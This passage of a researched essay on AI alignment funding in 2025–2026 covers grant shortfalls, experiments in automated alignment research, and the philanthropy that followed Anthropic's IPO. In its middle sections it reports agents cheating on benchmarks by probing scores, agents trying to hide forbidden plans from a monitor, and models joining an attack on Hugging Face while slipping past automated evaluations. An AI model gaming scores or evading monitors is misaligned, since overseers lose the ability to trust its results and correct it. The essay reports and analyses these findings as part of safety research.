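| Share of the 700 early rejections worth funding | Good projects left unfunded | Cost at £450,000 each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 41 | £18 million |
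| 10% | 111 | £50 million |
| 30% | 251 | £113 million |

The first row is about $25 million, a sixth of what Coefficient's technical safety team gave away in 2025. A single large donor could have covered it. Covering the last row would have taken almost as much as Coefficient's whole technical safety budget for the year. The real figure is probably nearer the top of the table, because the institute's staff thought the rejected applications were weaker than the shortlisted ones. But staff had to work closely with every applicant they shortlisted, so the shortlist may also have been short because there were too few staff.

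The best evidence about rejected projects still comes from the 2015 grants, where six of the eight projects below the cut-off went fairly well. If the 41 shortlisted projects rejected in 2026 were as good, about 30 of them would have been worth funding. A funder could test this by funding ten near misses chosen at random and comparing the results two years later, which would cost about £4.5 million.

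### Funding what grantmakers can judge

Some critics thought that the wrong projects were being funded. Open Philanthropy admitted that the list of research areas in its 2025 call for proposals was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, nearly all of them experiments on language models. It warned that proposals in three areas would face a high bar: more transparent designs for models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

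The foundation wrote in its call that it was far from confident that any existing technique would work on AI much smarter than people, and that the problem seemed to need fundamental research. Yet it made the most original attempts at that research harder to fund. It had practical reasons. The faults of a bad experiment usually show sooner than those of a bad theory, and three grantmakers with hundreds of proposals to read will make fewer mistakes on subjects they know. But conceptual work like *Corrigibility* is less likely to be funded under such a system.

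One of these critics became more hopeful about Coefficient after speaking to it three times. In a comment on Mendel's post, the critic wrote that the foundation was capable of funding work on the hardest parts of alignment, but that most of its grantmakers lacked the technical understanding to see which ideas might help. They also had few chances to learn, because nearly everyone who explained such ideas to them was asking for money. The critic admitted that people with this understanding were often bad at stating the case for experimental work fairly, so the grantmakers had some excuse for discounting what they said.

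In praising Mendel, a colleague unintentionally supported the complaint. The colleague wrote that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. This implies that whole areas of research were short of money until the foundation happened to hire the right person. A second large donor with different interests would reduce the problem, and the Alignment Project's grants to economists and mathematicians did so somewhat. But Coefficient remained so dominant that Muehlhauser described money from anyone else as scarcer than Coefficient's own.

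The critic sent Coefficient the names of about ten people who might make good grantmakers. Many didn't want to give up research but would consider regranting, in which a foundation gives someone a budget to distribute to others. Berger doubts that regranting saves much effort if it only moves grantmakers from one payroll to another. His objection applies less to researchers who would judge a few proposals a year in their own field and otherwise continue their research.

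## Paying for computation in place of researchers, 2026

Most of the shortages so far have been of researchers, mentors and grantmakers. If AI agents could do alignment research, a funder could get around many of these shortages by paying for compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team had planned to work this way, and its co-leader Jan Leike discussed the plan on the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). By 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, where he and his colleagues had begun to publish results from such agents. A new organisation, Resolution, also planned by then to automate alignment research with outside money.

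Agents would make late money much more useful. In the earlier example with λ = 0.5, a donor who wanted an extra year's progress needed nine times the staff with one year left, and couldn't get it at all with six months left, because recruits needed training. Agents need no training period, so four times the workforce would do in the first case and nine times in the second, since

0.5 × 9^0.5 = 1.5,

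which is the half-year of progress that was coming anyway plus the extra year. This counts an hour of an agent's work as equal to an hour of a researcher's, and people disagree about whether that is anywhere near true.

Earlier spending may also have bought less research because AI agents weren't yet available to do it. A donor in 2016 had to pay salaries and wait for people to learn. If useful agents were on their way, it might have been sensible to save the money for them.

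### The first experiments

In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton described an agent that, with very little human help, retrains a language model to remove a safety failure. They reported that the agent reduced political bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one kind of jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to do something harmful).

On 14 April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced a more ambitious test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem OpenAI's team had worked on in 2023, in which a weak model has to supervise a stronger one (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). Results were scored on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine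 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including the chips.

That is a lot of progress for less than half the price of an average Long-Term Future Fund grant in 2022, but it didn't carry over well. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether their score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the agents' tricks, and when they patched the test, the agents found new ones.

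Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours. That assumes λ, as defined earlier, is close to 1. In their own experiments, however, agents that started without separate directions soon crowded into a few ideas and made slower progress, an effect economists call stepping on toes. Giving each agent a different direction largely prevented the crowding.

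### Ten alignment failures

The most thorough experiment came in August, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether agents could find training methods that fix common faults in language models. They chose ten faults that other researchers had already learned to measure. They first called the work *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but by November they had narrowed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

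| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's stated belief instead of keeping to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | follows an instruction hidden in a document or other data |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | states something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
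| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then tried to fix the failure in a small model with public weights. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing how well it worked. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent had about 30 minutes on one high-end chip to train the small model, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours,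 or until their scores levelled off. They could not use the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, since an agent could otherwise have passed Claude's good behaviour on to the small model without discovering anything.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect score the method had closed:

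(new score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score).

A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the shares closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by fixing only the easiest version of a problem. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

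The agents found a working method for all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each failure, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up under Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When Chen and colleagues let the agents work on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

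### Twenty-eight researchers and $4 an hour

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose ideas. Each had worked on technical safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

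An agent cost about $4 an hour for the use of Claude, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The agents tested roughly 150 methods. The $960 excludes the chips that trained the target models and the time people spent building and checking the benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had to submit a design without trying it, while the agents could see each result and improve on it. The reported score was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it partly reflects luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and passed the capability check, but some of those ideas might have worked after a second attempt. The human participants also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. Chen and colleagues conclude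 more modestly that people can choose or build the benchmarks, agents can search for promising methods, and people can then refine what the agents find.

One of Anthropic's figures makes the agents' lead look larger than it was. On deception, it shows agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 85% is for the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six human proposals. Anthropic also writes that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human one, which implies that one person closed roughly two-thirds of the gap without running any experiments.

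Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results. But all the agents had read the literature, so they still relied on human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a technique that other researchers had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap on sycophancy, down from 29.4%, although this was tried only once. Earlier researchers had also created the benchmarks. A donor who had saved everything for 2026 would have left the agents with less research to read and fewer benchmarks to work on, which weakens the case for having waited.

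In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is the closest anyone has come to the 2023 plan, in which each model helps to align the next. But Sonnet 5 had the advantage of optimising for the same Petri audit that produced both scores, and the early version had already received some alignment training. Outside groups could rerun the main experiment using the code Anthropic published, but they could not rerun this test because it needed secret model weights.

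The researchers detected less cheating by the agents than in April. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these the agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, and warns that later models may not.

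### The same model without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no score to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question, from a group that included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data.

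Each agent had six days, $3,000 of API credits and access to chips to produce a paper good enough for NeurIPS. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded it as they would any submission. Unlike in other tests, the agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months thinking about the same question.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

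The failures were mostly errors of judgment. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. The other agent tried six approaches in 14 hours, dropped each on weak evidence, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of starting over.

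Both agents finished with more than half of their API credits unspent, so a larger grant would not have helped them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used up the $3,000 in just over two days but made most of the same mistakes.

Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and a better model might do better. But in late October, *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reported that the best results still came from agents working with human researchers, who mattered most when coming up with ideas.

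### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

The two studies are consistent. When results can be scored reliably, an agent with mediocre judgment can still succeed by trying 150 methods and keeping the best. Without a reliable score, it has to judge for itself whether a failed experiment refutes the idea or was just a bad experiment, and Opus 4.8 was poor at this.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), the best-known critique of automated alignment, relies on a similar distinction. It calls a task "crisp" if it has a clear standard of success, as proving a theorem does, and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts could disagree about the answer. Its main concern is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. The NeurIPS questions were fuzzy. The original authors were confident that they could tell a good answer from a bad one, but nobody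 can be that confident about whether a system much smarter than people is safe.

| How people can judge the work | Example | What agents had achieved by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a benchmark gives a score | making a model less sycophantic | beat 28 researchers' untested ideas |
| experts can recognise a good answer | an open question in machine learning | good engineering, two rejected papers |
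| experts' judgment is unreliable | deciding whether a superintelligent AI is safe | nobody knows how to test this |

Compute can't fully replace researchers while people are still needed to choose questions and judge answers. Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on an alignment project, with 70 spent trying out methods and 30 spent choosing the question and judging the answer. If agents do the first part instantly and for free, the same researchers can complete at most 100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 times as many projects, however many agents a donor pays for. The 70 and 30 are invented, but there is a limit whatever the true numbers are. Wen and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their experiment, and expect designing good evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

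A threefold gain would still be enormous for such a small field. Most of it would go to the experimental work that already had the most funding, and conceptual work like *Corrigibility* would get much less.

### Barak's argument for compute

The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks alignment mostly needs experimental work. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he argued that the field needs ways to use large amounts of compute to make models follow their users' intentions more closely, behave more honestly and be easier to monitor, and to develop methods for aligning many agents at once. He rejected the view that the field is missing "one clever idea". His evidence is that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, though not fast enough to keep up with the growing stakes.

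If Barak is right, the field can absorb far more money than the shortage of researchers suggests, because much of the money can go to chips. In Chen's experiment, a small example, the agents' scores kept rising as they tried more methods. But Barak does not think AI companies can leave the problem to agents. He wrote in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that AI safety "will not be solved on its own", and in March he called AI an aid to the research but not "a magic bullet". He thinks alignment can't wait for better agents, because companies will keep using their models for more dangerous work in the meantime.

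His programme also needs time because it runs experiments in repeated rounds. Chen's five agents tried about 150 methods in 48 hours, or roughly 30 rounds each, because each round needed only half an hour of training and a quick test. Some faults may appear only when an agent works on a task for days. If each test took two days, 30 rounds would take two months, and buying more chips would not shorten any single test. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. This supports Amodei's case for extra time, even in a field with plenty of agents.

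Somebody who agrees with Soares will think Barak has assumed away the hard part, because if alignment depends on concepts nobody has yet worked out, better scores on today's benchmarks are a poor guide to how much remains to be done. Barak's optimism also depends on models not scheming or colluding to any great extent, since people increasingly rely on some models to monitor others. He wrote that four months before OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. He acknowledged that if models start to scheme, it will be hard even to measure their alignment.

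### Who checks the work

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated research could go badly wrong even if the agents have no hidden goals. Developers would use one generation of agents to judge whether the next is safe. They can't test this directly by putting a new model in a position to cause a catastrophe and watching what it does, so they must rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. The agents could then produce a convincing case for safety that contains a mistake nobody notices.

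Combining many results makes this harder. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one safety test. If ten tests are truly independent, the chance that it passes all of them is

0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006,

or about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets the model through, the true figure is at least 5%, more than 8,000 times higher. Agents that share the same weights and training are especially likely to share a blind spot. An organisation that runs thousands of copies of one model may end up with a mountain of evidence that is worth little more than a single study.

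Human researchers make mistakes too. Physicists, for example, believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves. But Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. AI will also make some mistakes that no person would, such as naming a secret test of scheming "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read the name. Physicists could correct themselves through later experiments, but a developer who wrongly declares a model safe may release it before anyone finds the error. The forecasting group AI Futures also has doubts about companies' plans for automated safety work.

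Leike is more hopeful. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", and told Transformer for *No, alignment isn’t solved* that companies can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Small steps make it more likely that a mistake shows up while it is still harmless. But in the same article he said that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because today's models aren't really superhuman, and Bowkis and colleagues expect checking to fail once models become superhuman.

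Automated tests have already missed problems in much weaker systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a version of an Anthropic model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect that it was severely misaligned. Chen's agents were trying to raise scores on automated tests, and those scores are only as reliable as the tests.

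Agents might eventually do the checking as well, but current agents did not do well enough on HackBench, a benchmark in *Aligning Autoresearch* that tests whether research agents can locate cheating in a piece of work. For now, a funder who pays for thousands of hours of automated research also has to pay experienced people to check it, and such people were already scarce.

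## The new outside money of 2026

In July 2026, Resolution, a month-old nonprofit, announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That was slightly more than Coefficient's technical safety team had given away in all of 2025. Pirate Wires (2026) put it at about four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when OpenAI started out as a nonprofit.

Other outside money was growing too. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. By September 2026 it was on track for $2 billion, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that over $200 million of the 2025 total came from donors other than her and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz. FAR, which had said in 2023 that it could definitely use more money, announced over $30 million of commitments in *FAR.AI Secures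 Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

### A grant that depends on hiring

Resolution has a base grant of $108 million. Another $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on how well it hires and how much compute it needs.

Coefficient made the second part of the money depend on whether Resolution could use it, which suggests that it worried more about Resolution's capacity to spend the money well than about the cost. A funder short of money would more likely have required good results or contributions from other donors. This is only an inference, since any careful funder might hesitate to give $160 million to an organisation that had barely begun to hire.

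Hiring looks like much the harder of the two conditions to meet. In Anthropic's April experiment, an hour of an agent's work cost $22, including the chips. At that price, $52 million buys about 2.4 million hours, or nearly 1,200 years of full-time work. If we guess that a human researcher costs $500,000 a year with overheads, the same money buys 104 years of a researcher's work. Resolution could spend the money on agents very quickly, but it would still need people to choose the agents' tasks and check the results.

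Resolution hopes that focusing on theory will make the work easier to check. It argues that the best models can now make real progress on theory, and that theorists have more ways to tell whether they are right than experimenters who try to raise a benchmark score. This argument has some merit, since the April agents found many ways to cheat on their test, and cheating is much harder when a program checks every step of a proof. But a valid proof can still rest on assumptions that don't hold for a real model. Somebody has to notice when that happens, which takes the kind of judgment that the agents in the NeurIPS experiment lacked. Resolution also plans small and medium-sized experiments, but no large training runs. It would count good evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result.

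Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally offer, but says it won't match the shares that frontier companies give their staff. Those shares have made hiring harder as the companies' valuations have risen. They could make it easier once employees can sell them, because someone with several million dollars can afford to take a lower salary at a nonprofit. Resolution might therefore find it easier to hire from Anthropic in late 2027 than in 2026.

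Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, slightly less time than Open Philanthropy's 2025 call allowed for judging a full proposal alone. A grant this large also saves the time of the team's few grantmakers. The drawback is that a great deal of Coefficient's money now depends on one group's judgment, although Resolution will pass a small part of the base grant on to other alignment researchers and to services the whole field uses. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now.

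### Looking for founders and mathematicians

In September, Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten announced Coefficient's Project Tailwind, a call for people to found charities and companies working on technical AI safety or the infrastructure around it. Founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, and teams with a strong record can get more.

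The average grant from Coefficient's technical team in 2025 was under $800,000, so Tailwind offers more than twice that to people who have only an idea. Tailwind is also a sensible response to the shortage of places for beginners, since each new organisation can hire some of the people existing groups turn away. But each one also needs a leader, and a good researcher who becomes a chief executive has less time for research.

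Jacob Tsimerman, who has won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, is trying to bring experienced people into alignment research from outside the field. He is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians in the San Francisco Bay Area by January 2027 and to grow to between 30 and 100 by September. Aschenbrenner counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world in 2023. If Tsimerman comes near the higher target, the field will gain many people who can do the kind of conceptual work in *Corrigibility* that grantmakers had found hard to fund.

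But most of them may arrive late. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could do enormous damage within 6 to 12 months, and the larger group is due only at the end of that period. Even those who start in January will need time to learn the field. An extra year would help this institute much more than it would help a group that already has its staff.

Alexander recommends the work to mathematicians who feel that AI has left them little to do, and calls it "un-automatable". Resolution's plan assumes that AI can do a good part of alignment theory, which is nearly the opposite view. Both could be partly right if AI agents write the proofs and mathematicians choose which theorems are worth proving.

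### Why the donors could not pay earlier

Many of the people most likely to fund alignment research work at AI companies, and until November 2026 most of their wealth was in shares they could not freely sell. A private company usually decides when its staff may sell shares, how many, and to whom. A charity that receives such shares can't use them to pay its researchers until somebody buys them.

Anthropic's staff had a few chances to sell shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* described a 2025 buyback in which employees with at least two years at the company could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million per person. The buyback totaled several hundred million dollars. If the sellers had given a tenth of that to alignment research, they would have made a real difference to the field, but they could not have funded a grant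 as large as Resolution's every year.

Anyone who did sell shares and donate the proceeds missed a large rise in their value. The buyback valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and the public offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, or 24 times as much. The price of a single share rose less than that because Anthropic issued new shares in between. In hindsight, a dollar given in 2025 had to achieve up to 24 times as much as one given in late 2026 to be the better choice. Even the tenfold advantage that Ord thought plausible for early work on growing a field would not have been enough. Nobody in 2025 knew that the shares would rise so far.

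The founders' pledges grew in value in the same way. In January 2026 all seven of Anthropic's co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited an estimate that each was worth about $3.7 billion, which made the pledges worth roughly $21 billion in total. By the time of the public offering ten months later, they were worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press report in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The fivefold increase came solely from the rise in the value of the shares. The pledges are not legally binding.

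Unlisted shares explain well why Anthropic's staff gave little before 2026, but they explain much less about the field's main donor. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, which has been listed since 2012, and Berger blamed Coefficient's slow spending in 2024 on hiring and the foundation's own judgment. Unlisted shares also don't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which raised billions from investors in those years, did not pay outside researchers more.

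### Forty billion dollars a year

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Together with a private sale to other companies, the offering raised more than $107 billion. Nearly all of that went to Anthropic, which had promised to spend some $900 billion on computing power and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The money for charity has to come from the shares that founders, staff and a company fund still own. The seven founders sold about 23 million shares in the offering, a little over 1% of their holdings, for roughly $1.9 billion.

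Berger's projection of the charitable money is the one people quote most. At a July event, written up in Asterisk magazine's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors might hold $400 billion between them. If they spend 10% of that a year, they will spend $40 billion annually, four or five times what the Gates Foundation does. He took the 10% from *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), an essay by an executive at the payments company Stripe, and called that rate "not a crazy assumption". He warned that both numbers were highly uncertain, because the total depends on the value of two volatile companies and nobody has ever given away so much so quickly. The $40 billion is for all causes, including malaria and farm animals.

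Since then the first number has held up well. Ransohoff's estimate was about $370 billion, of which the OpenAI Foundation's stake accounted for $220 billion, leaving some $150 billion for Anthropic's donors. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* passes on a later estimate by TechCrunch:

| Source of the money | Estimated value |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of its shares | $80 billion |
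| Shares that employees have pledged | $23 billion |
| Shares that Anthropic has promised to add to those pledges | $53 billion |

Anthropic matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. The projected total of $156 billion is too small to include all of the founders' $112 billion. Even allowing for some overlap, Anthropic's share of the projection is now probably well above $150 billion. OpenAI, which accounts for the other half, had not yet gone public when Anthropic did.

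The spending rate is much more doubtful. Rob Reich, a political theorist who debated Berger at the event, pointed out that rich people in earlier waves of philanthropy gave away only about 1% or 1.5% of their wealth a year, even when they had promised much more. American law requires a private foundation to pay out only 5% a year, and it sets no minimum for a donor-advised fund, an account whose owner gets the tax deduction immediately and chooses the charities later. Firms that manage these funds earn fees on the money in them, so they gain when donors wait. Berger replied that donor-advised funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepted something close to that figure, but said that some people leave their money untouched for a lifetime, which the average doesn't show.

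He also suggested that this wave might be faster, because people who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have little reason to build a foundation that lasts for a century. If Anthropic's staff believe what their chief executive writes, they should want to spend the money soon.

The table below starts from Berger's $400 billion and assumes that 12% of the spending goes to AI safety, the share Open Philanthropy had given it by 2023. The new donors may well choose a higher share, since they know the subject, but only part of any safety money pays for alignment research. The last column shows what remains if the donors' assets lose 80% of their value.

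| Share of assets spent each year | All causes | AI safety | AI safety after an 80% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $4 billion | $480 million | $96 million |
| 5% | $20 billion | $2.4 billion | $480 million |
| 10% | $40 billion | $4.8 billion | $960 million |

Even at the slowest rate in this table, donors would spend three times as much on AI safety each year as Coefficient's technical team did in 2025. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell 2026) counts 30 to 60 grantmakers in the whole field. At the fastest rate, each of them would have to give out between $80 million and $160 million a year.

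The donors have been slow so far. KSL reports that many of Anthropic's employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Grants take time to produce finished projects, so little alignment research that depends on those shares will appear before 2028. By then, most of the extra time Amodei hopes to gain will probably have passed.

The first announced gifts are also for causes other than alignment research. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers, and Anthropic separately gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco. The US Treasury Secretary said at least one co-founder would give to a savings programme for children. In March, the OpenAI Foundation promised to grant $1 billion over the following year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*). That is a very large sum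 by the standards of alignment research, but less than 0.5% of the foundation's $220 billion stake.

In July, Berger argued that donors who have cash now should spend faster, because they can fill the best gaps before the new money arrives and build organisations able to use it. Coefficient is itself spending faster. This is good advice for alignment whether or not the $40 billion comes, since a group that starts hiring in 2026 will have trained staff when Anthropic's employees are free to give.

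### If the shares fall

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked what happens if the wealth disappears. His first question was how likely the leading AI companies are to lose roughly 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, a website for funding AI safety projects, wrote his questions in October for a strategy meeting. He published them a week after Anthropic's listing, with comments from about five people who knew the field.

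Claude had put the chance at 10%. One commenter, who was generally optimistic about the companies, would have guessed higher and thought it was "not that low". Investors were also nervous. The Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's first day of trading, and it fell another 2.3% that day.

A 10% chance of losing 80% of the money lowers the expected amount by only 8%. But organisations might hire people, rent offices and sign contracts for compute because they expect money that then vanishes. Something like this happened when FTX collapsed in 2022, but a crash in AI shares could hurt more funders at once. Chen suspects that the field's older donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also have much of their wealth in AI. An organisation can protect itself by keeping two years' salaries in reserve, but it does less research in the meantime.

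Another commenter thought a crash might not matter much, because research funding would be worth less in a world where AI had slowed down. That is reasonable if the shares fall because the technology has stopped improving, since alignment researchers would then get the extra time Amodei wants, though with less money to use it. But the shares could also fall for other reasons while AI kept getting more capable, and donors would then lose their money just when the research was most urgent. Some of Anthropic's investors already worry about cheap AI tools from open-source companies, and Chen raised the possibility that a government shuts Anthropic down in favour of a rival.

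There is also a conflict of interest. Coefficient gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, $36 million in November 2025, and Redwood was one of the two outside groups that OpenAI asked to analyse the attack on Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) raises the concern that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their early stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit so that they don't profit from it personally, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Coefficient could make that easier to believe by funding more work likely to embarrass Anthropic.

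### Elections, advocacy and new laboratories

Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, expected newly rich employees of AI companies to spend heavily on American elections and lobbying, and worried that only a handful of organisations in Washington could take the money. His example is a draft law from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and given more money to CAISI, the government's AI testing office. In return, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. The main safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan.

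Leicht liked the draft and admits that this colours his view. His broader complaint is that the groups are all betting that a better deal will come if they wait. He thinks more money will only make that bet bigger and the backlash stronger, and he would like donors to build a wider range of organisations first. Absorptive capacity is therefore a problem in politics too, and Leicht's remedy is much like Project Tailwind.

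Donations to candidates don't fund alignment research, but they don't necessarily take money away from it either. Astral Codex Ten points out that candidates and some partisan groups can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors, whereas large funders already cover most of the obvious causes in AI safety. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund cannot support political contributions or lobbying, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. An employee might therefore sensibly leave research to the foundations and give to politics personally. A law that delayed dangerous systems by a year would give researchers time that money could hardly have bought them directly, but if the spending provokes a backlash, they may end up with less time than before.

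Other critics think the movement already has too much money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, has mapped $2.9 billion of funding behind AI safety. Her total includes advocacy and other work as well as technical research, so it shows the movement's reach better than it shows what alignment researchers had to spend. Coefficient's technical safety team, the largest outside funder of such research, gave away about a twentieth of that sum in 2025.

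Investors have put about $23 billion into new AI laboratories, more than 140 times Resolution's grant. Some of these companies present safety as their aim while also working to make AI more capable. Safe Superintelligence, for example, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, intends both to build superintelligence and to make it safe. If such a company spent a tenth of its money on alignment, it could do more than most nonprofits. But its investors expect a return, so it has the same reasons as OpenAI to put alignment research second, and outsiders can't easily tell how it divides its chips between alignment and making AI more capable.

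A few of the new companies also help outside researchers. In August, Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that releases models with public weights, offered grants for safety research on such models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists possible projects, including how to strengthen a model's defensive computer skills without making it much better at attacks. Each grant provides up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service. A university group can use the credits to run experiments on a model whose weights it can study, which a grant for access to Claude or ChatGPT would not allow, but it needs other funding to pay researchers' salaries.

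## What companies did with a slowdown, July to December 2026

AI companies already had researchers, chips and models, so they did not have to wait for donors. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both said publicly that they had to strengthen their safeguards.

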